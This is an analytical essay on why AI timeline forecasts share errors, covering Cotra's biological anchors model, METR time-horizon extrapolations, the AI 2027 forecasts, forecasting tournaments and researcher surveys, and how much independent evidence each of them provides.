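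Randomness probably inflates the economists' correlations too. A sudden recession makes everybody's growth forecast too high, even that of an economist who used the evidence perfectly. Diebold and colleagues found that growth was practically unpredictable three quarters ahead, so surprises in the economy may account for much of the 0.84 correlation at that horizon. But future surprises can't explain why people in experiments make similar errors about distances and weights.

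Whether to remove the randomness depends on what the correlation is for. An estimate of how close a crowd's average will come to the truth should include it, because a surprise nobody could have foreseen still makes the average wrong. But even perfect forecasters with separate sources would share the error from such a surprise, so a test of whether forecasters rely on the same faulty report should exclude the randomness.

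### The bias-information-noise model

Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers published a more systematic way to separate these parts in 2021. Their bias-information-noise model combines everything that influences an event into one number, *Z*, whose variance across questions is 1. The event happens if *Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has an impression of *Z*, which the model converts into a probability, and the impression can be wrong in three ways:

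- Bias is the average difference between the impression and *Z*. A forecaster with a positive bias gives probabilities that are too high overall.
- Information is the covariance between the impression and *Z*. It would be 1 for somebody who knew everything that mattered and 0 for somebody who knew nothing, so a shortage of it leaves the forecaster unsure.
- Noise is the variance in the impression that has nothing to do with *Z*, such as a reaction to an irrelevant news story.

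A forecaster with information of 0.5 and no bias or noise makes no mistakes but still can't predict every outcome. Suppose two such forecasters each know a different half of what determines *Z*, and the events happen half the time. Their impressions are unrelated, and combining their evidence would reveal every outcome. But their errors, measured as probability minus outcome, correlate at 0.5. If both knew the same half, their errors would correlate at 1. The correlation between their impressions is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, which much better describes how much the second forecaster adds.

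The model also estimates how strongly different forecasters' impressions covary, which can reveal shared noise. For example, suppose two forecasters each have information of 0.4 and noise of 0.3, and their impressions have a covariance of 0.5. The information they share can't exceed 0.4, so they must also share noise of at least 0.1, a third of the noise each one has. If the covariance were 0.3, all of it could come from sound evidence both had seen, so the analyst couldn't tell whether they shared any noise.

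Satopää and his co-authors applied the model to a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Training forecasters, putting them in teams and selecting the most accurate ones all improved accuracy, and noise reduction was an important part of each improvement. Averaging the forecasts of a large crowd already removes individual noise, so it matters whether the noise these methods reduced was individual or shared.

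The model treats variation in forecasts as information if it is related to the outcomes and as noise if it isn't. Fitting the model therefore requires many resolved questions, so it can't be fitted to AGI forecasts alone.

### Does a larger crowd predict AI progress better?

If forecasters' errors on AI questions were independent, questions with more forecasters should have more accurate aggregates. Open Philanthropy (2023) published a test of this using a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that it had commissioned. Across 69 resolved questions with 25 to 100 forecasters each, the aggregate's accuracy was unrelated to the number of forecasters.

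Going from 25 independent forecasters to 100 would halve the typical error of their average. With ρ = 0.2, the error would fall by only about 5%, and with ρ = 0.6, by about 1%. A 5% difference would be impossible to see in 69 questions of varying difficulty, so the result is what one would expect from correlated forecasters, but it can't show how correlated they were. Randomness in the outcomes could also hide the benefit of a larger crowd, even if the forecasters' errors were independent. A separate analysis of a larger set of Metaculus questions found that accuracy rose with the number of forecasters. But as a question gets closer to resolving, it attracts more forecasters and more information comes out, so the extra forecasters may not have caused the improvement.

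In the tournament, Metaculus users underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated how fast computing hardware would improve and how many research papers would appear. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices. These errors offset each other when all 69 questions were pooled, so the forecasts appeared unbiased. When the crowd overestimated, it was often badly wrong, with the true value falling below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th.

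### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in 2022. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and could revise them over four months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 questions that have resolved. Four of them concerned AI performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

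| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress on all four, and the superforecasters were further off. With each outcome scored as 1, averaging the two groups' probabilities gives a squared error only 1% lower than the average of their separate squared errors.

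That figure overstates how much error two individual forecasters share. Each group's forecast already combines many people's forecasts, which removes most individual error before the groups are compared. The calculation also can't give a result below 50%, because a probability for something that happened can never be too high. And some of the error comes from randomness in the outcome, since even a perfect forecaster in 2022 might have given an Olympiad gold by 2025 a probability well below 100%.

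The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The two groups had 98% of their squared error in common on this question, and 91% on the question of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Superforecasters and experts seem to miss in the same direction on many technologies, but the direction varies with the technology.

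The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, so the participants must have had a good deal of individual error. But the median didn't clearly beat a simple algorithm that continued the existing trend.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for an "advanced AI" system shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered that question, so one or two people could have caused the increase. Until such a system arrives, nobody can tell whether discussion helped the superforecasters correct one another's mistakes or had the effect that Lorenz and colleagues observed, in which answers move closer to each other but not to the truth.

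### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025

The 421 participants in AI Digest's survey on AI progress were more bullish, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared the participants' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | slightly too low |
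| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | slightly too low |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14 billion too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% | 1.4 points too high |

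The median was too low on five questions and too high on two. It was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, so the crowd didn't make the same error on every question. Independent errors mostly cancel in a median of more than 300 people, so the large errors on Cybench and revenue were almost entirely shared.

The revenue error had at least two shared causes. The survey gave participants a combined revenue of $4.7 billion a year for the three companies, based on an outdated figure for OpenAI, when the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many participants also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, so the outdated number explains only part of the error.

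New evidence could also move forecasters together from underestimating a result to overestimating it. Before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored far higher on FrontierMath than any earlier system, the median forecast for that benchmark was about 30% below the eventual result. Afterward, the median was about 10% above the result.

Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. About 77% of the ranges contained it, so those who gave one weren't badly overconfident on average. If their errors had been independent, the proportion would have been similar for every question, give or take three or four percentage points. Instead it ranged from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified, because people tended to be right or wrong on the same questions.

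If errors are bell-shaped, that much variation between questions implies an error correlation of about 0.3, including the correlation that comes from the outcome's own randomness. The estimate is very rough because there were only seven questions, and the true figure could easily be 0.2 or 0.6. Participants may also have missed more often on revenue partly because they gave narrower ranges there.

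### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

These results provide fewer separate tests than there are questions, because all the benchmarks reflect the same overall pace of AI progress. If progress had slowed in 2023, the superforecasters and experts would probably have overestimated several scores at once, and both groups would seem too optimistic about AI. An analysis of 64 Metaculus questions on AI in 2021 found weak signs of excessive optimism, while Todd's more recent comparison found the opposite error in superforecasters, experts and the public. An analyst who moved every AGI forecast earlier because of the recent misses would be assuming that the next surprise will be in the same direction.

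Shared errors about benchmarks may not carry over to AGI dates. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because one of them doubts that the scores measure what matters. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They might make nearly identical errors about next year's scores but very different errors about AGI. Conversely, a crowd that predicts benchmarks well could share a mistaken belief about how far AI will still be from AGI once it has mastered them.

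Short-run accuracy hasn't shown which long-run views to trust. In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, the accuracy of participants' short-run forecasts was unrelated to their views on the risk of human extinction.

More of that tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and AI experts at 9%. If it happens, both groups will have made another large error in the same direction.

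## Which sources do AI timeline forecasts have in common?

Two sources underlie an unusually large number of AI timeline forecasts. The main source in the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, and since 2025 it has been METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

### How the biological anchors model arrives at a date

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with an interest in AI safety, asked Cotra, one of its senior researchers, in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her model compares the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI) with the computation a developer could afford, both measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

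Nobody knows how much computation transformative AI needs, so Cotra took six estimates from biology and gave each a weight. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* lists them.

| Anchor | What the training has to match | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation a brain performs while a child grows up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that finds out within minutes how well an action worked | 10³⁰ | 20% |
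| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, but it takes hours to find out | 10³³ | 30% |
| Genome | A system as fast as the brain, with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network that takes years to find out how well an action worked | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation performed over the course of human evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

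The weights add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% belongs to no anchor. The FLOP figures are central estimates with wide ranges. Epoch AI puts the bottom of the human-lifetime range at 10²⁴ FLOP and the top of the evolution range at 10⁵² FLOP.

All six anchors depend, directly or indirectly, on the assumption that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. A mistake in that figure affects all six, so they are not independent estimates.

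The rest of the model concerns growth. Cotra projected how much developers would spend on a training run, how many FLOP a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result. If *S*, *H* and *A* stand for spending, FLOP per dollar and the cumulative saving from algorithms since 2020, a developer in year *t* can afford the equivalent of *S*(*t*) × *H*(*t*) × *A*(*t*) FLOP at 2020 efficiency. This product is called effective compute. In outline, the probability of TAI by year *t* is then

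Σ *wᵢ* × P(*Rᵢ* ≤ *S*(*t*) × *H*(*t*) × *A*(*t*)),

where *wᵢ* is the weight on anchor *i* and *Rᵢ* is its uncertain requirement. With Cotra's inputs, this reaches 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and 78% in 2100.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) used the same model but moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons were that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought short-horizon training might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected.

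### What one wrong input does

Cotra said in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main components. Her main source for it was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months.

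That is an improvement of roughly 68% a year. Cotra expected slower progress towards transformative AI, about 30% a year in her model, because researchers can work directly on a narrow image test but not on a system that nobody has built.

In February 2026, Scott Alexander compared the model's inputs with what had happened since, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. She left out the growing length of training runs, but her larger error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year. Alexander's explanation is that the measured pace of this progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings.

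A simplified calculation shows how much the rate of algorithmic progress affects the forecast dates. It assumes that developers start from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and can afford 3.6 times as much computation each year, the growth rate Alexander takes from Epoch AI's data. The table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor at the two rates of algorithmic progress. It omits the human-lifetime anchor, which effective compute would reach within two years at either rate.

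| Anchor | Algorithms improve 30% a year | Algorithms improve 200% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2030 | 2027 |
| Medium horizon and genome | 2035 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 2039 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2047 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates are later, partly because spending can't grow at this rate forever. The faster rate of algorithmic progress brings every date forward, and the most distant dates move the most. A reader who replaced all of Cotra's weights would therefore still have inherited her error about algorithms. Changing the weights often made little difference to the median. Convergence Analysis reports an earlier test in which Alexander lowered the growth assumptions and put all the weight on one anchor at a time. For four of the six anchors, the median still fell between 2030 and 2070.

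The error also passed into later models. Tom Davidson's 2023 version added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, but it kept a similarly low rate of algorithmic progress. When John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's figures, the date became 2030. Cotra's own 2022 update seems to have kept the error too. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten counted about five changes in the update that shortened her timeline, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress.

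Alexander observes that 2030 matches current opinion. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some people who hold that opinion also use Epoch AI's data. The 2052 median hasn't been proved wrong. Researchers have measured the pace of algorithmic progress, but TAI hasn't arrived, so there is no date to compare with the forecast. Alexander calls the 2050s implausible because of what other forecasters now expect.

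Anyone who adopted the model's probabilities would also have adopted its overconfidence, along with its predicted date. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that it treated important growth rates as single values rather than ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

### Was it only one input?

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects the idea that Cotra's model was nearly right, arguing that estimating the computation needed for AGI was the hard part and that her anchors had no sound connection to it. By her estimate, for example, more than 90% of the computation behind the evolution anchor took place in nematodes. The nervous systems of these tiny worms had little bearing on how human intelligence evolved.

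The essay grants that rough estimates can work well when errors in different inputs cancel. If five numbers are each wrong by a factor of two, their product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five when the errors are in unrelated directions, but by a factor of 32 when they are all in the same direction. Cotra's inputs were closer to the second case, since Alexander found that her smaller errors were all in the same direction as the large one.

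The two writers also disagree about test-time compute, the computation a model does while working on an answer. The essay attributes much of the recent acceleration to increases in test-time compute, and treats them as the kind of new development that the forecasting model couldn't predict. Alexander accepts that something changed in about 2024, but he thinks the change is too small to matter when the distance to TAI is about twelve orders of magnitude.

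Who is right matters a lot to anyone who built a forecast on the model. A wrong growth rate is easy to replace, but if the anchors are meaningless, every forecast that uses them shares an error of unknown size and direction.

### Who built on the model

Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021) summarised the evidence for general readers and put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and he noted that six of the nine pieces in his summary table were Open Philanthropy analyses.

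In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (2022), a group of volunteers compared Karnofsky's forecast with the three sources that gave probabilities for particular years: a survey of AI experts, Cotra's model and a report by Davidson. They judged his forecast reasonable in light of these sources and found that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the Open Philanthropy reports. They also asked him to explain how much weight he had given each source.

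This review usefully tested whether the forecast followed from the sources, but not whether the sources would be wrong together. Karnofsky had written elsewhere that his best guesses were similar to the estimates from Cotra's model, so an analyst who averages the two forecasts is largely counting the same evidence twice.

Forecasters with the same employer can still reach different answers. Davidson's report, also for Open Philanthropy, did not use comparisons with the brain. It treated each year of AI research, or each increase in researchers or computation, as a trial that had so far failed, and estimated how likely the next trials were to succeed. It gave about a 20% chance of success by 2100, while Cotra's model gave nearly 80%.

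Epoch AI released a timeline model, the Direct Approach, in May 2023. The Direct Approach keeps Cotra's comparison between the computation TAI needs and the computation developers can afford, but it replaces the anchors with scaling laws, which are measured relations between an AI system's training computation and its performance. It also uses newer data for the other inputs. Convergence Analysis gives the Direct Approach's median as 2033.

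The Direct Approach isn't affected by errors in Cotra's figures for brains and evolution. But both models assume what Convergence Analysis calls the scaling hypothesis, that neural networks will become arbitrarily capable mainly through more computation. If transformative AI needs a discovery that computation alone doesn't bring closer, both models' forecasts will be too early.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, has also praised Cotra's model. The essay replying to Alexander repeats an allegation that Kokotajlo based AI 2027 on that model, replacing the anchors with his own estimate of the required computation.

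### Whom do people defer to?

Clarke conjectured that his community's knowledge of timelines came from about ten people. If he is right, that limits how much evidence the community's consensus provides. If everyone copies one of ten people whose errors are equally large and independent, and each of the ten has the same number of followers, the community's average forecast is as accurate as the average of ten independent forecasts. If instead 40% of the community copies one person and the rest divide evenly among the other nine, it is only as accurate as the average of five.

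A survey in *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) gives some idea of how often people defer to the same forecasters. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. They could name themselves if they relied on their own view. Respondents named Cotra and themselves at least twice as often each as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky formed a middle group, and everyone else was well behind. Giving three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third changed the order slightly but not the general picture.

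Clarke thought some of these people's views depended on the same assumptions, so he also grouped the answers, putting Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report in one cluster. A respondent who named all three people might have had only one main source.

The survey results contradict the strongest reading of Clarke's conjecture. He had expected less variety among the people named and fewer respondents relying on their own views. But he also suspected that some of the less popular figures deferred to the popular ones. If so, the survey did not capture part of the dependence.

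The answer "my own view" is also ambiguous. One of Clarke's examples of clear reporting was someone who spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's biological anchors model and gets 2030. That person could reasonably claim an independent impression, but their forecast would still share the model's structure and any numbers they left unchanged. Clarke acknowledged that respondents may have differed on what counted as deferring and what counted as judging for themselves.

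People may not know when they are deferring. In a comment on Clarke's earlier post, Emrik argued that someone who hears a date along with technical reasons may believe the reasons persuaded them when they actually just trusted the speaker. They will also have heard only the arguments the speaker chose to pass on. Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, described the opposite habit, which he called anti-deference. If a community regards a critic such as Gary Marcus as unreliable, its members may respond to his doubts about AI by expecting AGI even sooner. They would then share an error because they all reacted against the same person.

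Anyone who saw the forum post could take the survey, and Clarke said that the respondents probably didn't represent the forums' users, let alone everyone who discusses timelines. He and a commenter both suspected that respondents overstated their reliance on their own views because having one is prestigious. The survey recorded only how respondents ranked their sources, so it can't show whether someone's first choice counted for 90% of their forecast or 35%.

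### Forecasters outside the circle

Most AI researchers don't belong to these forums, and many may never have used Cotra's model. In surveys of researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. If Cotra's 2020 report had persuaded many researchers, the date would probably have moved by more than a year. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released, the date moved 13 years earlier.

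Forecasters with strong track records were probably more exposed to models like Cotra's, which reason from specific inputs such as computation. The Samotsvety group moved its AGI dates considerably earlier in an update, and Epoch AI attributes much of the change to a shift towards models of this kind.

The 2022 tournament comparing superforecasters with experts allows a more direct test because it asked about some of the same inputs. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the participants' answers into the Direct Approach and compared the results with Epoch AI's defaults.

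| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median date for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's chance of TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Participants' own chance of TAI by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

The median moved by up to 29 years although the model's structure stayed the same. Growth in spending was the largest cause of the difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The last row is stronger evidence that the participants were not relying on this type of model. Even with the participants' own inputs, the model gave a probability of TAI four times as high as the experts' and 14 times as high as the superforecasters'. The gap depends partly on the definition of TAI, since the participants gave their own probabilities for a year in which the world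 economy grows by more than 15%.

However, the tournament wasn't wholly separate from Cotra's work. One team explained that its members with higher spending forecasts "follow Cotra" in expecting fast growth to continue. The question on algorithmic progress asked how far training efficiency would improve on the AlexNet test, and several teams started from the 44-fold improvement that Hernandez and Brown had measured. The superforecasters' range implies an improvement of about 23% to 58% a year, and the experts' range implies 41% to 70%. Anyone who uses these answers to forecast TAI is relying on the same easy test that misled Cotra, even if the answers were sensible for image recognition and the participants hadn't read her report.

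Forecasts can also have similar medians without sharing a model. Convergence Analysis warns against reading too much into agreement among forecasts, partly because of information cascades and partly because of Platt's law. This is an old observation that people tend to predict advanced AI is about 30 years away, whenever they are asked. Cotra's 2020 median, which was 32 years away, fits this pattern.

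### METR's time horizon

Forecasters in 2025 could extrapolate from a measure of what AI systems can do, which Cotra lacked in 2020. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. If it succeeds half the time on tasks that take people an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour. (In Cotra's anchors, "horizon" means the delay before a system learns how well an action worked.) METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

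The AI 2027 project relied on this trend. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Its first method extended METR's trend to the time horizon that Lifland and Jurkovic thought such a system would need.

Lifland and Jurkovic's second method partly overlaps with their first because it also uses METR's tasks. It predicts when AI will master RE-Bench, a METR set of machine-learning research tasks, and then adds the time needed to close several remaining gaps. Both estimate that the time horizon gap will take the longest to close, at 18 months for Lifland and 16 for Jurkovic. They also used METR's task suite to estimate the gap for handling large, complex codebases. If AI systems do better on METR's tasks than on real work,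 both methods will give dates that are too early.

Lifland and Jurkovic started from the same measurement, an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used the same doubling time, 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run trend and faster recent growth. But they disagreed about the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic estimated a month and a half. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work timed with the best engineers, which he considered equivalent to ten years on METR's scale.

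The table separates what they shared from what they didn't. It is based on a working year of 2,000 hours and leaves out the other parts of their model, such as the time needed to make the system cheap and fast.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Required time horizon | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 16.3 | 10 |
| Time if each doubling takes 4.5 months | 6.1 years | 3.7 years |
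| Time if each doubling takes 7 months | 9.5 years | 5.8 years |
| Time if the first takes 4.5 months and each later one 10% less than the one before | 3.1 years | 2.4 years |

If the doubling time is seven months, Jurkovic's forecast is about two years too early and Lifland's is more than three years too early. Both forecasts would have this error even though Jurkovic and Lifland made separate judgements about the required horizon.

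The last row shows how an assumption can hide a disagreement. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. The required horizon then has little effect on the forecast, and the gap between the forecasts shrinks from more than two years to about eight months. Lifland gave this pattern a 45% probability and Jurkovic gave it 40%, which helps explain why the first method produced a median of 2027 for both.

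They also shared software. A bug in the simulation for the second method exaggerated how much early AI systems would speed up research, which shifted the median by about nine months.

Other forecasters extended METR's trend separately. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed a doubling every 170 days and found that AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% time horizon. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months and that, if this continued, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take people weeks. These estimates are useful checks on METR's arithmetic, but they don't test whether its tasks represent real work.

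### What happens when METR corrects its figures

METR found a problem in its own analysis in March 2026. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* describes a fix that cut the time horizon values for recent models by up to 20%. Many people use these values, but the fix changes a forecast very little.

If time horizons double every four months, a 20% cut to a model's time horizon puts it about a third of a doubling behind where it seemed to be, which is less than six weeks of progress. The cut also makes the trend look slightly slower, because six apparent doublings in two years become 5.7 and the doubling time rises from 4.0 months to 4.2. For a forecaster who needs ten more doublings, the two effects together add three to four months to the forecast.

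The correction couldn't have affected the numbers Lifland and Jurkovic used in April 2025, because those came from METR's earlier report. The UK institute and Anthropic published their readings after the correction, so they may already have allowed for it. Forecasters still using the January 2026 figures would all have had to move their forecasts a little later.

Mistaking the doubling time or misunderstanding what a given time horizon means would be much more damaging. Forecasts also share the risk that growth in computation will slow. Time horizons have lengthened while developers were rapidly increasing the computation they use, and Redwood Research expected that increase to start slowing towards the end of its four-year extrapolation. If it does, the error may affect every forecast that extended the trend, as well as any that still uses a descendant of Cotra's model.

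### Adding other evidence

The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular updates to the AI 2027 forecasts, has tried to reduce its dependence on METR's time-horizon measure. Its original model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) named two weaknesses in this approach: nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, and forecasters strongly disagree about whether the time-horizon trend will accelerate.

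The update therefore added two other measures: the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. The forecasters gave coding uplift the most weight. An uplift of 1 means AI provides no help, so they extrapolated the uplift minus 1.

Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which he treated as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give 2030.

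He was struck that time horizons, revenue and uplift gave "basically the same answer, independently". They are independent in one useful way, since a flaw in METR's tasks wouldn't distort a company's revenue. But all three are used only to estimate the effective compute that an automated coder needs. The same model then turns each estimate into a date, so an error in its assumptions about compute growth would affect all three dates.

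The same people also chose the inputs. They acknowledge in a footnote that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he settled on his inputs for it. Kokotajlo calculated a doubling time of three and a half months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, but he used five months because he was partly deferring to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

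METR is also still a source. Kokotajlo took his lower bound for uplift from a METR study. Later in 2026, the whole team moved its dates for a superhuman AI researcher earlier, to 2027, because of an estimate of Anthropic's pace that also came from a METR study.

Forecasters who share all this evidence still disagree. In April 2025, Jurkovic's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, both adjusted for factors outside their models. Three forecasters from FutureSearch applied the second method with their own estimates and arrived at 2033. They expected the time-horizon gap to close faster than Lifland and Jurkovic did, but they expected AI to take far longer to learn to work without outside feedback. Lifland's and FutureSearch's 80% ranges both extended past 2050.

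## How much independent information do expert surveys and community medians contain?

Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 researchers is part of a series that AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has run since 2016. The newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. They gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

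The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for AGI dates in April and May 2026. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports. The table lists these results alongside the Metaculus medians.

| Group | When they answered | Forecasters | Milestone | Median |
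|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | HLMI | 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | Full automation of all occupations | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | at least 264, including superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | included above | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
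| Metaculus users | July 2026 | about 1,900 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | about 1,800 | "Weakly general" AI, an easier target | August 2028 |
| Cybernews's researchers | October 2026 | 103 | AI that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 3 to 5 years away |

The LEAP dates assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Given that assumption, the experts put a 50% chance on AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers these to 40% and 60%, so the unconditional 50% point would be around 2057. In the Cybernews poll, 22% of the researchers said that AGI already exists, so they disagree partly about whether it has arrived.

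According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts shows most of its questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so the 2042 date probably comes from fewer than 1,580 people.

### How far a question's wording moves a whole group

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they can do every task in every occupation. Grace (2017) points out in *Some survey results!* that full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than HLMI. In every survey round, researchers have predicted that it will come much later than HLMI.

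| Survey | HLMI | All occupations | Gap | Years away when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 38 and 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 24 and 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 18 and 74 |

(For the 2022 survey, Portfolio gives an HLMI date of 2059.)

The gap in years has nearly halved since 2022, but the occupations milestone has stayed about four times as far away as HLMI. Such a steady effect is unlikely to be due to chance. AI Impacts assigns the question wordings at random, so the groups should have similar beliefs about AI on average.

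The order of the milestones sets a minimum for the researchers' error, even before either one arrives. If full automation comes no later than HLMI, the errors in the medians (2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation) differ by at least 56 years, so at least one median is wrong by 28 years or more. Surveying more researchers would not shrink that error. The argument fails if an occupation is more than its tasks, for example because customers want a person to be accountable.

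The same effect appeared in 2016, when AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers. The median respondent put the 50% point for HLMI 40 years away and the 50% point for all occupations 90 years away. Asked about the chance within 20 years, the median respondent said 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for all occupations, a thousandfold difference. Answers in 2016 too depended on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities. Respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving said 40 years, but those asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%.

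Careless drafting probably doesn't explain all this, because AI Impacts had test respondents talk through the questions before each survey. It has kept all the wordings in later rounds so readers can see the effect of wording.

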